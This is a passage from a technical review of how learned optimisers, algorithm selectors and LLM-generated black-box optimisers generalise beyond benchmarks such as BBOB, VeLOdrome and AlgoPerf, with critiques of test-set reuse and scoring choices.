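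Large changes in R² led to smaller changes in the final choice of optimiser. In a test with all six optimisers, the selector with value-based features had a 70% chance of beating the single best solver on original instances and a 60% chance on stretched ones. With rank-based features, the chances were 65% and 62%. An oracle that always made the best choice would have reached about 76%, because even a perfect selector uses evaluations on the sample.

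All these results come from leave-instance-out testing. When Tanaka and colleagues left out whole functions instead, R² was negative in every condition, with medians between −0.94 and −0.16. Always predicting the training average would have scored no lower than about −0.09, so using the features made the predictions worse, and neither remedy changed that.

### Is leaving out a whole function too hard a test?

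BBOB's designers chose its 24 functions to differ from one another, so the suite has few examples of each kind of difficulty. A selector may fail under leave-problem-out because no training function resembles the one left out, and a better method would then fail too. Even Petelin and Cenikj consider BBOB poorly suited to this test, because its functions are too few and too dissimilar. But they reject starting with the easier leave-instance-out test, because progress on it may not lead to progress on new functions.

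The difficulty also depends on which function is left out. If a tester leaves out the rotated ellipsoid, the unrotated one stays in the training set. Similarly, leaving out one of the two Schaffer functions, f17 and f18, keeps the other, which has the same formula. Other functions have no such close variant, and an average over all 24 rounds combines both kinds of case.

Tanabe defends leave-problem-out by arguing that practical problems also differ from the training functions. He cites a study of neural network design in which the landscape differed from every BBOB function. Selectors can pass this test. With one portfolio of four optimisers, one of Tanabe's selectors often beat the single best solver under leave-problem-out, but that portfolio lacked the strongest all-round optimiser, which made the baseline easier to beat. Another type of selector, tested on five-variable functions, won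 in all 31 repetitions for 11 of 14 portfolios under leave-instance-out, but never won for 7 of the 14 under leave-problem-out.

Blended functions are a test of intermediate difficulty. *MA-BBOB* (Vermetten, Ye and colleagues, 2023) generates them by mixing BBOB functions in various proportions. Selectors trained on the original functions still lost to the single best solver, a version of CMA-ES, on these blends. Since the blends fill some of the gaps between BBOB functions, this suggests that wide gaps are not the only reason selectors fail. However, that version of CMA-ES came first on an even larger share of the blends than of the original functions, which left a selector little to gain. *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues, 2025) compared standard features with several learned by neural networks, and none of them led to a selector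 that beat the single best solver on blends unlike its training problems.

The trouble may come from the features as well as the supply of functions. In *On the Structural (Dis)agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and colleagues (2026) grouped 8,280 blended problems by similarity, once with each of four feature sets. The groupings differed markedly, so whether a new problem resembles the training problems depends on the choice of features.

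Tests on practical problems more directly address the complaint that leave-problem-out is artificially hard. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors on one of four problem sets and tested them on all four. Two sets were artificial (BBOB and a collection of CEC functions) and two were practical (planning robot movements and drone flight paths). The selectors chose among eight optimisers, and the baseline always used the one with the best average performance on the training set.

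Selectors trained on one set seldom beat the baseline on another. On six-variable problems, the clearest success was a selector trained on the CEC functions and tested on drone paths, which improved on the baseline by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain that large requires a baseline score of 0.2 or less, so it partly reflects how badly the optimiser favoured on the CEC functions did on drone paths. The selectors trained on BBOB and on drone paths had in effect learned to copy the baseline, as each chose a single optimiser most of the time (90% for BBOB and 96% for drone paths).

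When Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues merged the four sets for training and testing, every selector beat the baseline. They conclude that selectors need more varied training data. But recognition could also explain the result, because they found that the practical problems' features hardly overlap with those of the artificial functions. A model could therefore identify which set a problem comes from and choose the optimiser that usually does best on that set. That would be enough for someone planning another drone flight, but testing whether varied training helps with an unfamiliar kind of problem would require leaving one of the four sets out of training entirely.

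## Learned optimisers for neural networks beyond their training tasks

Algorithm selectors choose among optimisers that people have already designed. A learned optimiser has an update rule, the formula that turns gradients into changes to the current solution, that is itself a product of training. Most research on such rules concerns neural networks. The solution is then the network's parameters, which number from thousands to billions, and the objective is the loss, which measures the network's errors on its data. (Learned black-box optimisers, which receive no gradients, are the subject of the next section.)

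Training an update rule takes a lot of compute, so it is worthwhile only if the rule speeds up the training of many later networks. Those networks will differ from the ones the rule was trained on. Meta-generalisation is how well the rule works on them.

### How training produces an update rule

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient multiplied by a step size, the learning rate, which a person chooses. A learned optimiser replaces this product with a function U, usually a small neural network with its own parameters φ. Training works on two levels:

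inner level: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − U(gradient at θₜ, running averages of earlier gradients; φ)

outer level: choose φ to minimise F(φ) = Σᵢ (1/T) × [Lᵢ(θ₁) + … + Lᵢ(θ_T)]

Here θₜ stands for the network's parameters after t steps, and Lᵢ is the loss on task i. A task combines a dataset, a network and a loss function. In the inner loop, the current rule trains a network for T steps. The outer loop, or meta-training, then adjusts φ to lower the losses summed over the tasks. Some projects use only the final loss of each run.

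Suppose U multiplies the gradient by φ, the network has one parameter θ that starts at 1, the loss is aθ²/2, and the inner run lasts one step. Meta-training with a = 1 finds φ = 1, which reaches the minimum at 0 in that step. When the same rule is applied with a = 3, θ moves from 1 to −2, then to 4, and diverges. Meta-training on both losses gives φ ≈ 0.36, which converges on both but diverges when a = 6.

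To improve φ, the outer loop has to estimate how F changes with φ. Differentiating through the whole inner run gives a product with one factor for every step. If each factor is 1.01, the product over 2,000 steps is more than 400 million, so the estimates are often useless. Evolution strategies avoid differentiation. They add a small random vector ε to φ, run the inner loop with φ + ε and again with φ − ε, and average the following over many draws:

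ε × [F(φ + ε) − F(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of each entry of ε.

A full inner run for every estimate is slow, so many projects use truncated runs and update φ about every 50 steps. Judging a rule only by the current segment would favour rules that make quick progress but cause trouble later. Persistent evolution strategies, a common remedy, add up the random changes from every segment so far, including the current one, and use this sum in place of ε.

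A learned rule can overfit its meta-training tasks in several respects:

- **Architecture:** gradients in one kind of network may have statistics that differ from those in another.
- **Model size:** meta-training requires thousands of inner runs, so most of them use small networks.
- **Run length:** small errors accumulate, and a rule may become unstable after more steps than it ever took in meta-training.
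- **Loss scale:** as in the example above, a suitable step on one loss can be far too long on another.

### VeLO and its own test suite

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this overfitting by training their optimiser on a very broad set of tasks. The training used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of work by one of Google's AI chips). The tasks included image classifiers, language models, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, and even other learned optimisers. The researchers also modified tasks at random, for example by changing the numerical precision. They gradually increased the size of the networks and the length of the runs, but sampled quick tasks more often to save computation. They also rescaled each task's estimated gradient to the same length, so that tasks with large losses would not dominate.

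VeLO applies a tiny network, with two layers of four units, to every parameter. A larger recurrent network sets the tiny network's weights for each layer of the model, using information such as the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. The user therefore has to state the number of steps in advance, but does not choose a learning rate. Meta-training minimised the final training loss, so the loss sometimes levels off or rises partway through a run.

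Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on VeLOdrome, their own suite of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. Their main baseline was Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of its gradients. They tried 15 learning rates for Adam on each task and counted how many steps it needed to reach the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, over four times as many on about half of them, and over 16 times as many on more than 14%. VeLO also usually beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task.

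VeLO's results on the VeLOdrome tasks are strong, but Metz and colleagues describe these tasks as similar to those in meta-training. The suite therefore mostly measures how well VeLO works on new examples of the kinds of task it was trained on.

### How AlgoPerf scores training algorithms

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) ran a more independent test in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They used four workloads from AlgoPerf, a neural network training benchmark maintained by MLCommons. Each workload has a fixed dataset, network, loss and target, and AlgoPerf measures how long each optimiser takes to reach the target.

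To set a target, Rezk and colleagues ran every optimiser several times and recorded its performance after 75% of the allowed time. They took the median for each optimiser and used the best median as the target. They set separate targets for the training data and for validation data, which the network does not train on.

The next step is to compare times. Let r be an optimiser's time to the target divided by the fastest optimiser's time. A performance profile plots, for each factor τ, the share of workloads on which r is at most τ. The score is the area under this curve from τ = 1 to some maximum τ_max, divided by τ_max − 1. This equals the average over workloads of

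(τ_max − r) / (τ_max − 1)

with zero for a workload where the optimiser misses the target or r exceeds τ_max. If τ_max is 4, an optimiser that takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest earns 0.83 on that workload. One that is fastest everywhere scores 1.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out that this score depends on which algorithms take part, and that an algorithm gets no credit for a target it misses. Both properties affected VeLO's results.

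### VeLO on four AlgoPerf workloads

Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers in default settings. The workloads were predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying images (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG).

Their first finding was that the number of steps given to VeLO in advance needs tuning. When they gave it the full length of the run, VeLO reached the training target on OGBG but not on Criteo. When they gave it 75% of that length, it reached the target on Criteo but not on OGBG. Validation results were less sensitive. Both settings reached the same three validation targets, although the 75% setting was 18% faster on OGBG.

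The table shows average losses after a fixed number of steps, where lower is better.

| Workload | VeLO, training | Best baseline, training | VeLO, validation | Best baseline, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

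VeLO had the lowest training loss only on OGBG and the lowest validation loss only on ImageNet. The best baseline also varied from task to task, so a user would not have known in advance which one to run instead.

The speed scores are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that VeLO "does not provide faster training" suggests:

| Optimiser | Training targets, by time | Validation targets, by time | Validation targets, by steps |
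|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO, full length stated | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, 75% stated | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On training targets, Adam was the fastest on every workload. This counts heavily against VeLO, which was meta-trained to minimise training loss. On validation targets, both versions of VeLO were faster than every baseline. Rezk and colleagues suggest VeLO did better there because it fitted the training data less closely and so overfitted less.

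The last column shows how much the score depends on the list of entrants. When training was measured in steps, VeLO with the full length reached all four validation targets and Adam reached only two, yet Adam scored higher. One reason is that VeLO was scored against its own second version, which was faster on ImageNet and OGBG. The published scores imply that optimisers received no credit beyond roughly 1.5 times the fastest one's step count. On that assumption, removing the second version would raise VeLO's score from 0.39 to about 0.7 and put it ahead of Adam.

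Each of the four workloads is worth up to 0.25 of the score, and small differences can decide whether an optimiser gets any of it. On FastMRI, Adam finished the timed runs at 72.61% on the validation measure, just below the 72.67% target, and scored zero on that workload. The choice of workloads is also hard to interpret. In an appendix, Rezk and colleagues say they chose workloads close to VeLO's meta-training tasks, which would make its failures more damaging, but in the main text they partly attribute those failures to the benchmark being less similar to those tasks than VeLOdrome was.

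The baselines were weaker than they could have been because Rezk and colleagues did not tune them, so the comparisons VeLO lost are more informative than those it won. The appendix also lists a tuned baseline, which reached 77.4% validation accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.9% for VeLO. The tuned baseline's training loss was 0.55, about five times VeLO's and twelve times Adam's. Training loss is a proxy for performance on new data, and on this workload the optimisers with the lowest training loss did not produce the best classifiers.

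### Celo and random rescaling

Few laboratories could repeat VeLO's meta-training to improve it. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) asked how far a learned rule could generalise after only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. They used four tasks, each of which trains a network with one hidden layer of 32 units to classify 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers or common objects.

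They used task augmentation to get more variety from these tasks. At the start of each inner run, they drew a number c between 0.001 and 1,000, divided the network's initial parameters by c, and multiplied the parameters by c whenever the network computed its output. The initial output stays the same, but the training dynamics change. If c is 10, the stored parameters are ten times smaller and their gradients ten times larger. A step of 0.0001 in a stored parameter changes the effective parameter by 0.001. A rule that suits only one scale of parameters and gradients will do badly on many of these runs.

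Celo also separates the direction of an update from its overall size. Moudgil and colleagues first meta-train a small network that proposes a change for each parameter. They then freeze this network and meta-train a scheduler that sets the step size during the run.

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 tasks from VeLOdrome, including language models and larger image classifiers. They divided tuned Adam's final loss by Celo's on each task, then averaged the middle half of these ratios across tasks to limit the effect of outliers. A score above 1 means a lower loss than Adam's. Celo scored 1.20, or 1.07 without task augmentation. Training both parts at once reduced the score to 0.89, which they attribute to overfitting on the four tasks.

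The VeLO in this comparison was a smaller copy that Moudgil and colleagues had meta-trained on the same four tasks, and it scored about 1.0. The comparison is good evidence that Celo's design makes better use of a narrow training set, but it does not show that Celo beats the original VeLO. The test runs also lasted 2,000 steps, the same as the longest meta-training runs, so they did not test generalisation to longer training.

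### Celo2 and a language model with 1.3 billion parameters

The successor, Celo2, is simpler and needed even less meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained it for 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four image tasks, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, hundreds of thousands of times as many as the networks in meta-training had. Training remained stable, and Celo2 outperformed tuned AdamW, the standard version of Adam for language models. The original VeLO did not generalise to this model.

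One important change in Celo2 was output normalisation, which divides the changes for each layer by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. If the small network outputs changes of 0.003 and −0.004 for a layer with two parameters, the normalised changes are 0.85 and −1.13. Outputs of 0.3 and −0.4 would give the same result. The rule therefore learns the relative size and sign of the changes within a layer, and cannot memorise step sizes that suit only its training tasks.

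The other change left the overall step size to the user. Moudgil and colleagues replaced Celo's learned scheduler, which they blame for its failure on large models, with a standard schedule. They tried seven learning rates for each model. The best one fell from 0.000464 for a 30-million-parameter language model to 0.00002 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one, a factor of about 23. AdamW's best learning rate fell by a factor of about 100, so Celo2 still needs some adjustment, though perhaps less than AdamW.

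Experiments on the 30-million-parameter model measured the effect of each choice. The values are validation losses for a version of Celo2 without orthogonalisation, a matrix operation that the full version includes.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 3.812 |
| No output normalisation | 3.961 |
| Output normalisation added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

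These results suggest that much of the difficulty with narrow training sets concerns scale. Four tiny image tasks contain little information about the right step size for a large language model, but an optimiser can learn a useful update direction from them once normalisation and augmentation prevent its rule from depending on scale. Training on a broader set of tasks may still be useful, because the comparison also favours Celo2 in tuning. VeLO set its own step size throughout the run, while Celo2's users chose the best of several runs for each model.

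The comparison with AdamW also has a weakness. One AdamW setting controls how quickly it forgets old squared gradients. Moudgil and colleagues set it to 0.999, although they call 0.95 the standard value in recent language-model work and use 0.95 in Celo2. However, they searched more learning rates for AdamW than for Celo2, at least on the smallest model. On three Atari games, where gradients are noisy and the objective shifts during training, Celo2 performed about as well as tuned AdamW.

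### Tasks that served for both design and testing

Moudgil and colleagues call all these language models out-of-distribution because meta-training used only images. But they chose Celo2's design by comparing versions on the 30-million-parameter language model, then included the same model in their generalisation results. They selected the small network's width, output form, type of normalisation and a forgetting rate this way. Although they made these choices by hand after meta-training, this is still a form of fitting.

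The earlier paper has the same problem. Moudgil and colleagues compared the variants of Celo on the same 17 tasks that they used to compare it with other optimisers. In both projects, these tasks were not used in meta-training, but they were used in designing the rule. The final scores are therefore likely to be somewhat optimistic because of the optimiser's curse.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Task augmentation lowered the loss by 0.6, which is too much to dismiss as a lucky choice among a few versions. A hidden layer of 8 units beat one of 16 by only 0.045, and that advantage might not hold on another task. The larger language models are better tests because Moudgil and colleagues did not select the design on them, but these models share the smaller model's architecture and are trained on similar text. The image and Atari results are more independent.

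A newer project has a similar overlap. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELO, a method for meta-training on longer runs. Ordinary meta-training keeps restarting from new networks, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the rule already handles well. ELO saves the state with the lowest loss in a run and often resumes from there. To keep this stable, the rule first imitates a hand-designed optimiser and gradually switches to minimising the loss. Meta-training Celo2's design with ELO took less than seven GPU-hours.

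The researchers tried several probabilities of resuming from a saved state. On a small ImageNet task, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but they chose 0.8 because it worked best on a 124-million-parameter language model. They used a 30-million-parameter language model to decide which optimiser the rule should imitate. They then reported both language models as out-of-distribution tests.

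### Results against Muon and tuned AdamW

AdamW is no longer the only strong baseline. Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024, keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and orthogonalises it, which makes the update about equally strong in all of its main directions. Celo2 applies Muon's orthogonalisation to the output of its learned network. Moudgil and colleagues compared the two using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in what it orthogonalised. On the 124-million-parameter model, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its final loss was 3.3559 and Muon's was 3.3564, so by the end the learned network had gained almost nothing over a simple average of gradients.

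ELO improved on Celo2 in every test. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimiser. For the image tasks, they also tuned how strongly to distort the training images. The table compares the ELO version of Celo2 with the two hand-designed optimisers.

| Test | Against tuned AdamW | Against Muon | Role in ELO's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 30 million parameters | Better | Better | Choice of optimiser to imitate |
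| Language model, 124 million | Better | Better | Choice of resume probability |
| Language model, 1.3 billion | Better | Worse | None reported |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% against 75.8% | Not tested | Checks on a low-resolution version |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 76.4% against 74.0% | Not tested | Checks on a low-resolution version |

The learned rule beat Muon on the two language models that had guided its design and lost on the third. Benchmark overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty with scale. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Three language models are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but testing on a moderately sized workload that was not used in the design would help.

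*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes an optimiser that used even less meta-training, 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. In this design, a small network sets the weights on averages of gradients from different periods of the run. Without further tuning, the optimiser beat Adam on small language models, a vision transformer and networks that classify items in a graph.

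Choi and colleagues used default settings for Adam and did not test Muon. Plain gradient descent with momentum beat the learned rule on one of two measures for the vision transformer. The learned rule's validation loss was 9% lower than Adam's on BERT, a language model, but only 0.4% lower on a small GPT model. In both runs, Adam still trained the embedding and output layers. When the learned rule updates every parameter, a step takes 14% longer than Adam's on BERT and 2.3 times as long on GPT. Choi and colleagues compared the losses after equal numbers of steps, so the small gain on GPT might disappear if training time were equal.

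AlgoPerf would be a good benchmark for settling such comparisons because it measures time and fixes the workloads in advance. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results, for 13 submissions that each had to use one configuration across nine workloads. None of the 13 was a learned update rule, so the benchmark currently provides no evidence of how Celo2 or ELO would rank.

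Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the parameters over time and needs no learning-rate schedule, came first with a score of 0.57. A well-tuned submission that was effectively ordinary AdamW came second with 0.52, and Muon came sixth with 0.42. The winner reached only six of the nine targets, and no submission reached the target for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Muon reached the language modelling target in about a third of the allowed time, while the winner missed it. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all targets 12% easier, Muon rose to first place.

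Muon's rank also depends on how much tuning the rules allow. In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of several optimisers and calculated the average speed-up over the time budget. With the best configuration for each workload, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW scored 1.51. With one configuration for all workloads, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99. A learned rule that beats tuned Muon on one language model might therefore lose to AdamW across nine workloads, or the other way round.

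Celo2 would face the same difficulty, because its best learning rate varied 23-fold across just three language models. To enter this contest, it would need either one learning rate that works tolerably on all nine workloads or an automatic way to set one. Celo's learned scheduler was meant to set the rate automatically, but Moudgil and colleagues removed it because it did not generalise.

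## Black-box optimisers learned or written by language models on synthetic functions

Learned update rules such as Celo2 need gradients, which a black-box problem does not supply. Researchers have two other ways to produce a black-box optimiser automatically. In meta-black-box optimisation, they train a policy, usually a small neural network, to adjust a hand-designed search algorithm during the run. In automated design, a language model writes the optimiser's code, a benchmark scores it, and the model revises the best versions. Both methods use many evaluations, so researchers usually rely on artificial functions, most often BBOB.

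### A policy that adjusts the search

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe a simple example called DQN-DE. It searches with differential evolution, whose two main settings are the scale factor F and the crossover rate, which determines how many coordinates a candidate takes from the new point. Before each generation, a network with about 37,000 parameters picks one of five values for each setting, for 25 possible combinations.

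The network's inputs are the share of the budget used, the relative improvement since the start, and the size of the best value so far, with the last two on logarithmic scales. If a run has used 2,500 of 10,000 evaluations and lowered the best value from 999 to 99, the inputs are (0.25, 0.33, 0.20). Differential evolution then produces one generation with the chosen settings. The reward is 1 if the best value improved and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, the network learns to predict how much future reward each combination of settings will bring, and after training it always picks the combination with the highest prediction.

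Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBox-v2*, give the general training objective:

J(θ) = average over the training functions of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and r_t is the reward at step t. The formula averages over benchmark functions, so the benchmark becomes the training target.

DQN-DE also shows how a policy can learn the wrong thing. Its reward is a proxy, since a hundred tiny improvements receive a hundred times the reward of one large one. Its input also depends on the scale of the objective. If someone added 1,000 to every value in the example, differential evolution with the same settings would keep the same candidates, but the network's input would change to (0.25, 0.08, 0.30), and its choice of settings might change too. The Rubber Ruler Test exposed the same weakness in algorithm selectors.

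### Learned methods inside and outside BBOB

Ma and colleagues used their MetaBox-v2 benchmark platform to compare 15 learned methods with five classical ones. They trained the learned methods on eight BBOB functions in ten variables and tested all 20 methods on the other 16. As in leave-problem-out testing, the test functions themselves were not used in training.

Learned methods had the best result on 14 of the 16 functions. Ma and colleagues write that these methods beat the classical ones by orders of magnitude, but this is true of only some functions. The table gives average final results for seven of the functions, where lower is better.

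| Test function | Best classical method | Best learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp ridge | 0.86 | 0.0018 |
| Different powers | 0.00027 | 0.000000004 |
| Griewank–Rosenbrock | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Schwefel | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gallagher, 21 peaks | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Katsuura | 1.27 | 0.48 |
| Lunacek | 40.6 | 24.1 |

The 14 wins by learned methods are also only slightly more than expected by chance. Learned methods made up 15 of the 20 entrants, so they would have won about 12 of the 16 functions if all entrants had been equally good. The wins were spread across several methods, but a user has to pick one in advance. Three learned methods ranked highest overall, followed by SHADE, a classical method from 2013. Eight learned methods ranked below the original particle swarm algorithm from 1995.

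Ma and colleagues then ran the trained methods, without retraining, on four other test sets: noisy BBOB functions in 30 variables, protein docking, drone path planning and hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings of machine learning models). Classical methods such as plain differential evolution (DE) and SHADE held up better across these sets, while almost all the learned methods had uneven results. DEDDQN, a 2019 method whose policy chooses which mutation rule differential evolution uses, showed the clearest reversal. It ranked second overall on BBOB and was best on several functions, but its advantage reversed on the protein problems.

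Ma and colleagues suspect overfitting. The evaluation budget may also have contributed, because MetaBox-v2 allows 20,000 evaluations on the BBOB functions and only 2,000 on the protein problems. A policy trained on long runs may explore too much in a short one. Running DEDDQN on the BBOB test functions with 2,000 evaluations would help separate the two explanations.

Ma and colleagues also tested a much larger change of problem by using policies trained on the ten-variable functions to optimise neural networks that control a simulated ant robot. These networks have 4,328 to 6,440 parameters. GLEET, which ranked sixth on BBOB, matched or beat CMA-ES, while LDE, which ranked first, did much worse as the number of parameters grew. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies' architectures, since GLEET uses a transformer and LDE an older kind of recurrent network. Three related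 tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but the BBOB ranking was again a poor predictor of performance.

Ma and colleagues propose measuring generalisation by the exponential of a method's average relative change in performance from its training set to the other test sets. A method that scores 0.9 in training and 0.6 elsewhere gets 0.72, while one that scores 0.2 everywhere gets 1. Selecting methods by this indicator alone would therefore favour those that performed poorly in training. Two of the weakest methods on BBOB, GLHF and LES, had by far the highest values.

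### Training on more varied functions

Researchers can generate a wider training set if BBOB is too narrow. *Instance Generation for Meta-Black-Box Optimization through Latent Space Reverse Engineering* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) starts from 32,400 shifted and rotated BBOB functions and computes landscape features for each. A trained neural network compresses these features into two numbers, which place each function on a plane. For each point on a 16 by 16 grid over the plane, a search program builds formulas from symbols such as +, sin and exp until it finds one whose features place it close to that point. This produces 256 functions spread fairly evenly over the plane.

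Wang and colleagues trained four methods on this set and on three alternatives of the same size: shifted and rotated copies of BBOB functions, blends of BBOB functions from the MA-BBOB generator, and functions from an earlier formula-search method. They held back a quarter of each set and combined them into one synthetic test. Higher scores are better.

| Training set | DEDDQN | LDE | SYMBOL | GLEET | Average |
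|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread functions | 0.815 | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.798 |
| BBOB copies | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.794 |
| BBOB blends | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Earlier formula search | 0.805 | 0.822 | 0.691 | 0.809 | 0.782 |

The new set raised the average score by 0.004 over plain copies of BBOB and by 0.016 over the worst alternative. The 0.004 difference could easily be luck, because the standard deviations are around 0.05 and Wang and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of method and training set, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

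The results do not follow diversity closely either. Wang and colleagues measured diversity using how often various optimisers solve the functions. The blends were somewhat more diverse than the copies on this measure, but three of the four methods did better after training on the copies.

They also tested the 16 trained policies on hyperparameter tuning, drone path planning and protein docking. The evenly spread set did best overall, which is some evidence that it helps on practical problems. However, the published measure is the average of 1/rank, which does not show how much it helps. The training set in first place gets 1 and the runner-up gets 0.5, whether the margin is 0.001 or 0.1.

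Part of the gain may come from training on different numbers of variables rather than on more varied landscapes. The new functions have two, five or ten variables, while the BBOB copies and blends all have ten, and the tuning problems in MetaBox-v2 have between 2 and 16. Training on BBOB copies with the same mixture of dimensions would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

### A language model that writes the optimiser

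LLaMEA, a system by Niki van Stein and Thomas Bäck, uses a language model to write optimisers in Python. In LLaMEA's original form, the model writes one program, and the system runs it on benchmark functions and adds the score and any error messages to the next prompt. The model then writes a new version, and the system keeps the better of the two.

*LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model's uncertainty to choose the next point. The prompt includes a working template because the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced nothing useful without one. In the version with the largest population, the language model writes 16 new programs from eight parents, by refining one parent or combining two. The best eight of the 16 become the next parents. Each search stops after 100 programs or 30 minutes.

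The score rewards low error throughout the run. An error of 10,000 or more earns 0, an error of 10⁻⁸ or less earns 1, and each tenfold reduction in between adds one twelfth. A program with an error of 1 for its first 50 evaluations and 0.01 for the next 50 therefore scores 0.42. A program that crashes scores 0.

The benchmark becomes the target when software uses these scores to decide which programs the model sees next. The scores seem to have little direct effect on the code the model writes. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, traced how much each part of a prompt influenced the code that six open language models wrote. The parent program's score had the least influence in all six, while the example code and the short instruction to refine it or try something new had some of the most. A language model can therefore produce code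 that fits a benchmark without any attempt to exploit it, because it keeps revising programs that happened to score well.

### How far LLaMEA-BO's programs transfer

Li and colleagues used ten of the 24 BBOB functions to guide their search, each in five variables and three instances. They left out some functions whose optima tend to lie near the centre, to avoid producing programs with a centre bias. The final BBOB test used three new instances of all 24 functions, so 14 functions were new and the other ten were new instances of functions used in the search. The table compares the two best generated programs with HEBO, the strongest human-designed method in the test.

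| Variables | ATRBO (generated) | TREvol (generated) | HEBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.415 |
| 20 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| 40 | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.372 |

(Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the scale is wider from ten variables upwards.)

ATRBO had the largest lead with five variables, the setting used in the search, but fell behind HEBO with 40. TREvol had a smaller lead with five variables but stayed ahead in all four settings. The program that does best under search conditions does not always transfer best. The scores are averages over all 24 functions, and separate averages for the 14 new ones would be a cleaner test.

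Bayesmark, a collection of hyperparameter tuning tasks, is the stronger test because none of its tasks were used to guide the search that generated the programs. With 30 evaluations per task, the programs were competitive on several types of machine learning model. On decision trees and random forests, they did clearly worse than LLAMBO, a method that consults a language model during tuning. Li and colleagues suspect that LLAMBO's language model had memorised settings that generally work well for these popular models.

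Memory could have helped LLaMEA-BO in a different way, by letting Gemini reuse designs that people developed on BBOB. BBOB's definitions have been public since 2009, so Gemini's training text very probably included them, along with many papers on which optimisers do well there. Random shifts stop a program from relying on a memorised optimum but don't prevent this reuse, so the BBOB result is weaker evidence of invention. Memory is a less likely explanation for the Bayesmark results, because the finished programs contain no language model that could recall good settings.

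### HADA and its held-out functions

Yu and colleagues' system, HADA, combines the two methods by having language models rewrite a meta-black-box optimiser. One agent edits the code for the policy, the search algorithm and the training procedure. A second agent edits both agents' instructions. HADA started from DQN-DE and ran for 100 steps, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Yu and colleagues report results on 16 "held-out" BBOB functions in 20 variables. The score measures how much of the gap between the starting value and the optimum a run closes, as a fraction. HADA's best optimiser averaged 0.967, compared with 0.894 for GLEET, the next best of ten methods, and 0.883 for DQN-DE.

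The search apparently used these functions. According to the paper's description of its settings, the system scored each new version by training it briefly and then running it on the test set. The published search history is consistent with this, since its scores are close to those in the final test (0.877 and 0.883 for the starting version, 0.971 and 0.967 for the winning one). If so, the agents had up to 100 attempts to find code that did well on the 16 functions, although the policy never trained on them. The difference of 0.073 from GLEET is large for a lucky choice among 100 versions, but it may reflect a design that suits these particular functions.

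Yu and colleagues report that HADA improves on GLEET by 121.7%. They measure both methods from CMA-ES, which had the lowest average, 0.834, and HADA's lead over CMA-ES is about 2.2 times GLEET's. Measured from plain differential evolution instead, the improvement would be about 226%, so the percentage depends mostly on the choice of baseline. The share of the gap left unclosed is more informative, at 3% for HADA and 11% for GLEET.

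CMA-ES is also an unstable baseline. It scored 0.04 on f19, and excluding that one function would have moved it from last place to about third. This may be partly due to the scoring, which measures each run's improvement relative to its own starting error. A run that reduces the error from 100 to 1 scores 0.99, but a run that reduces it from 2 to 1 scores only 0.5.

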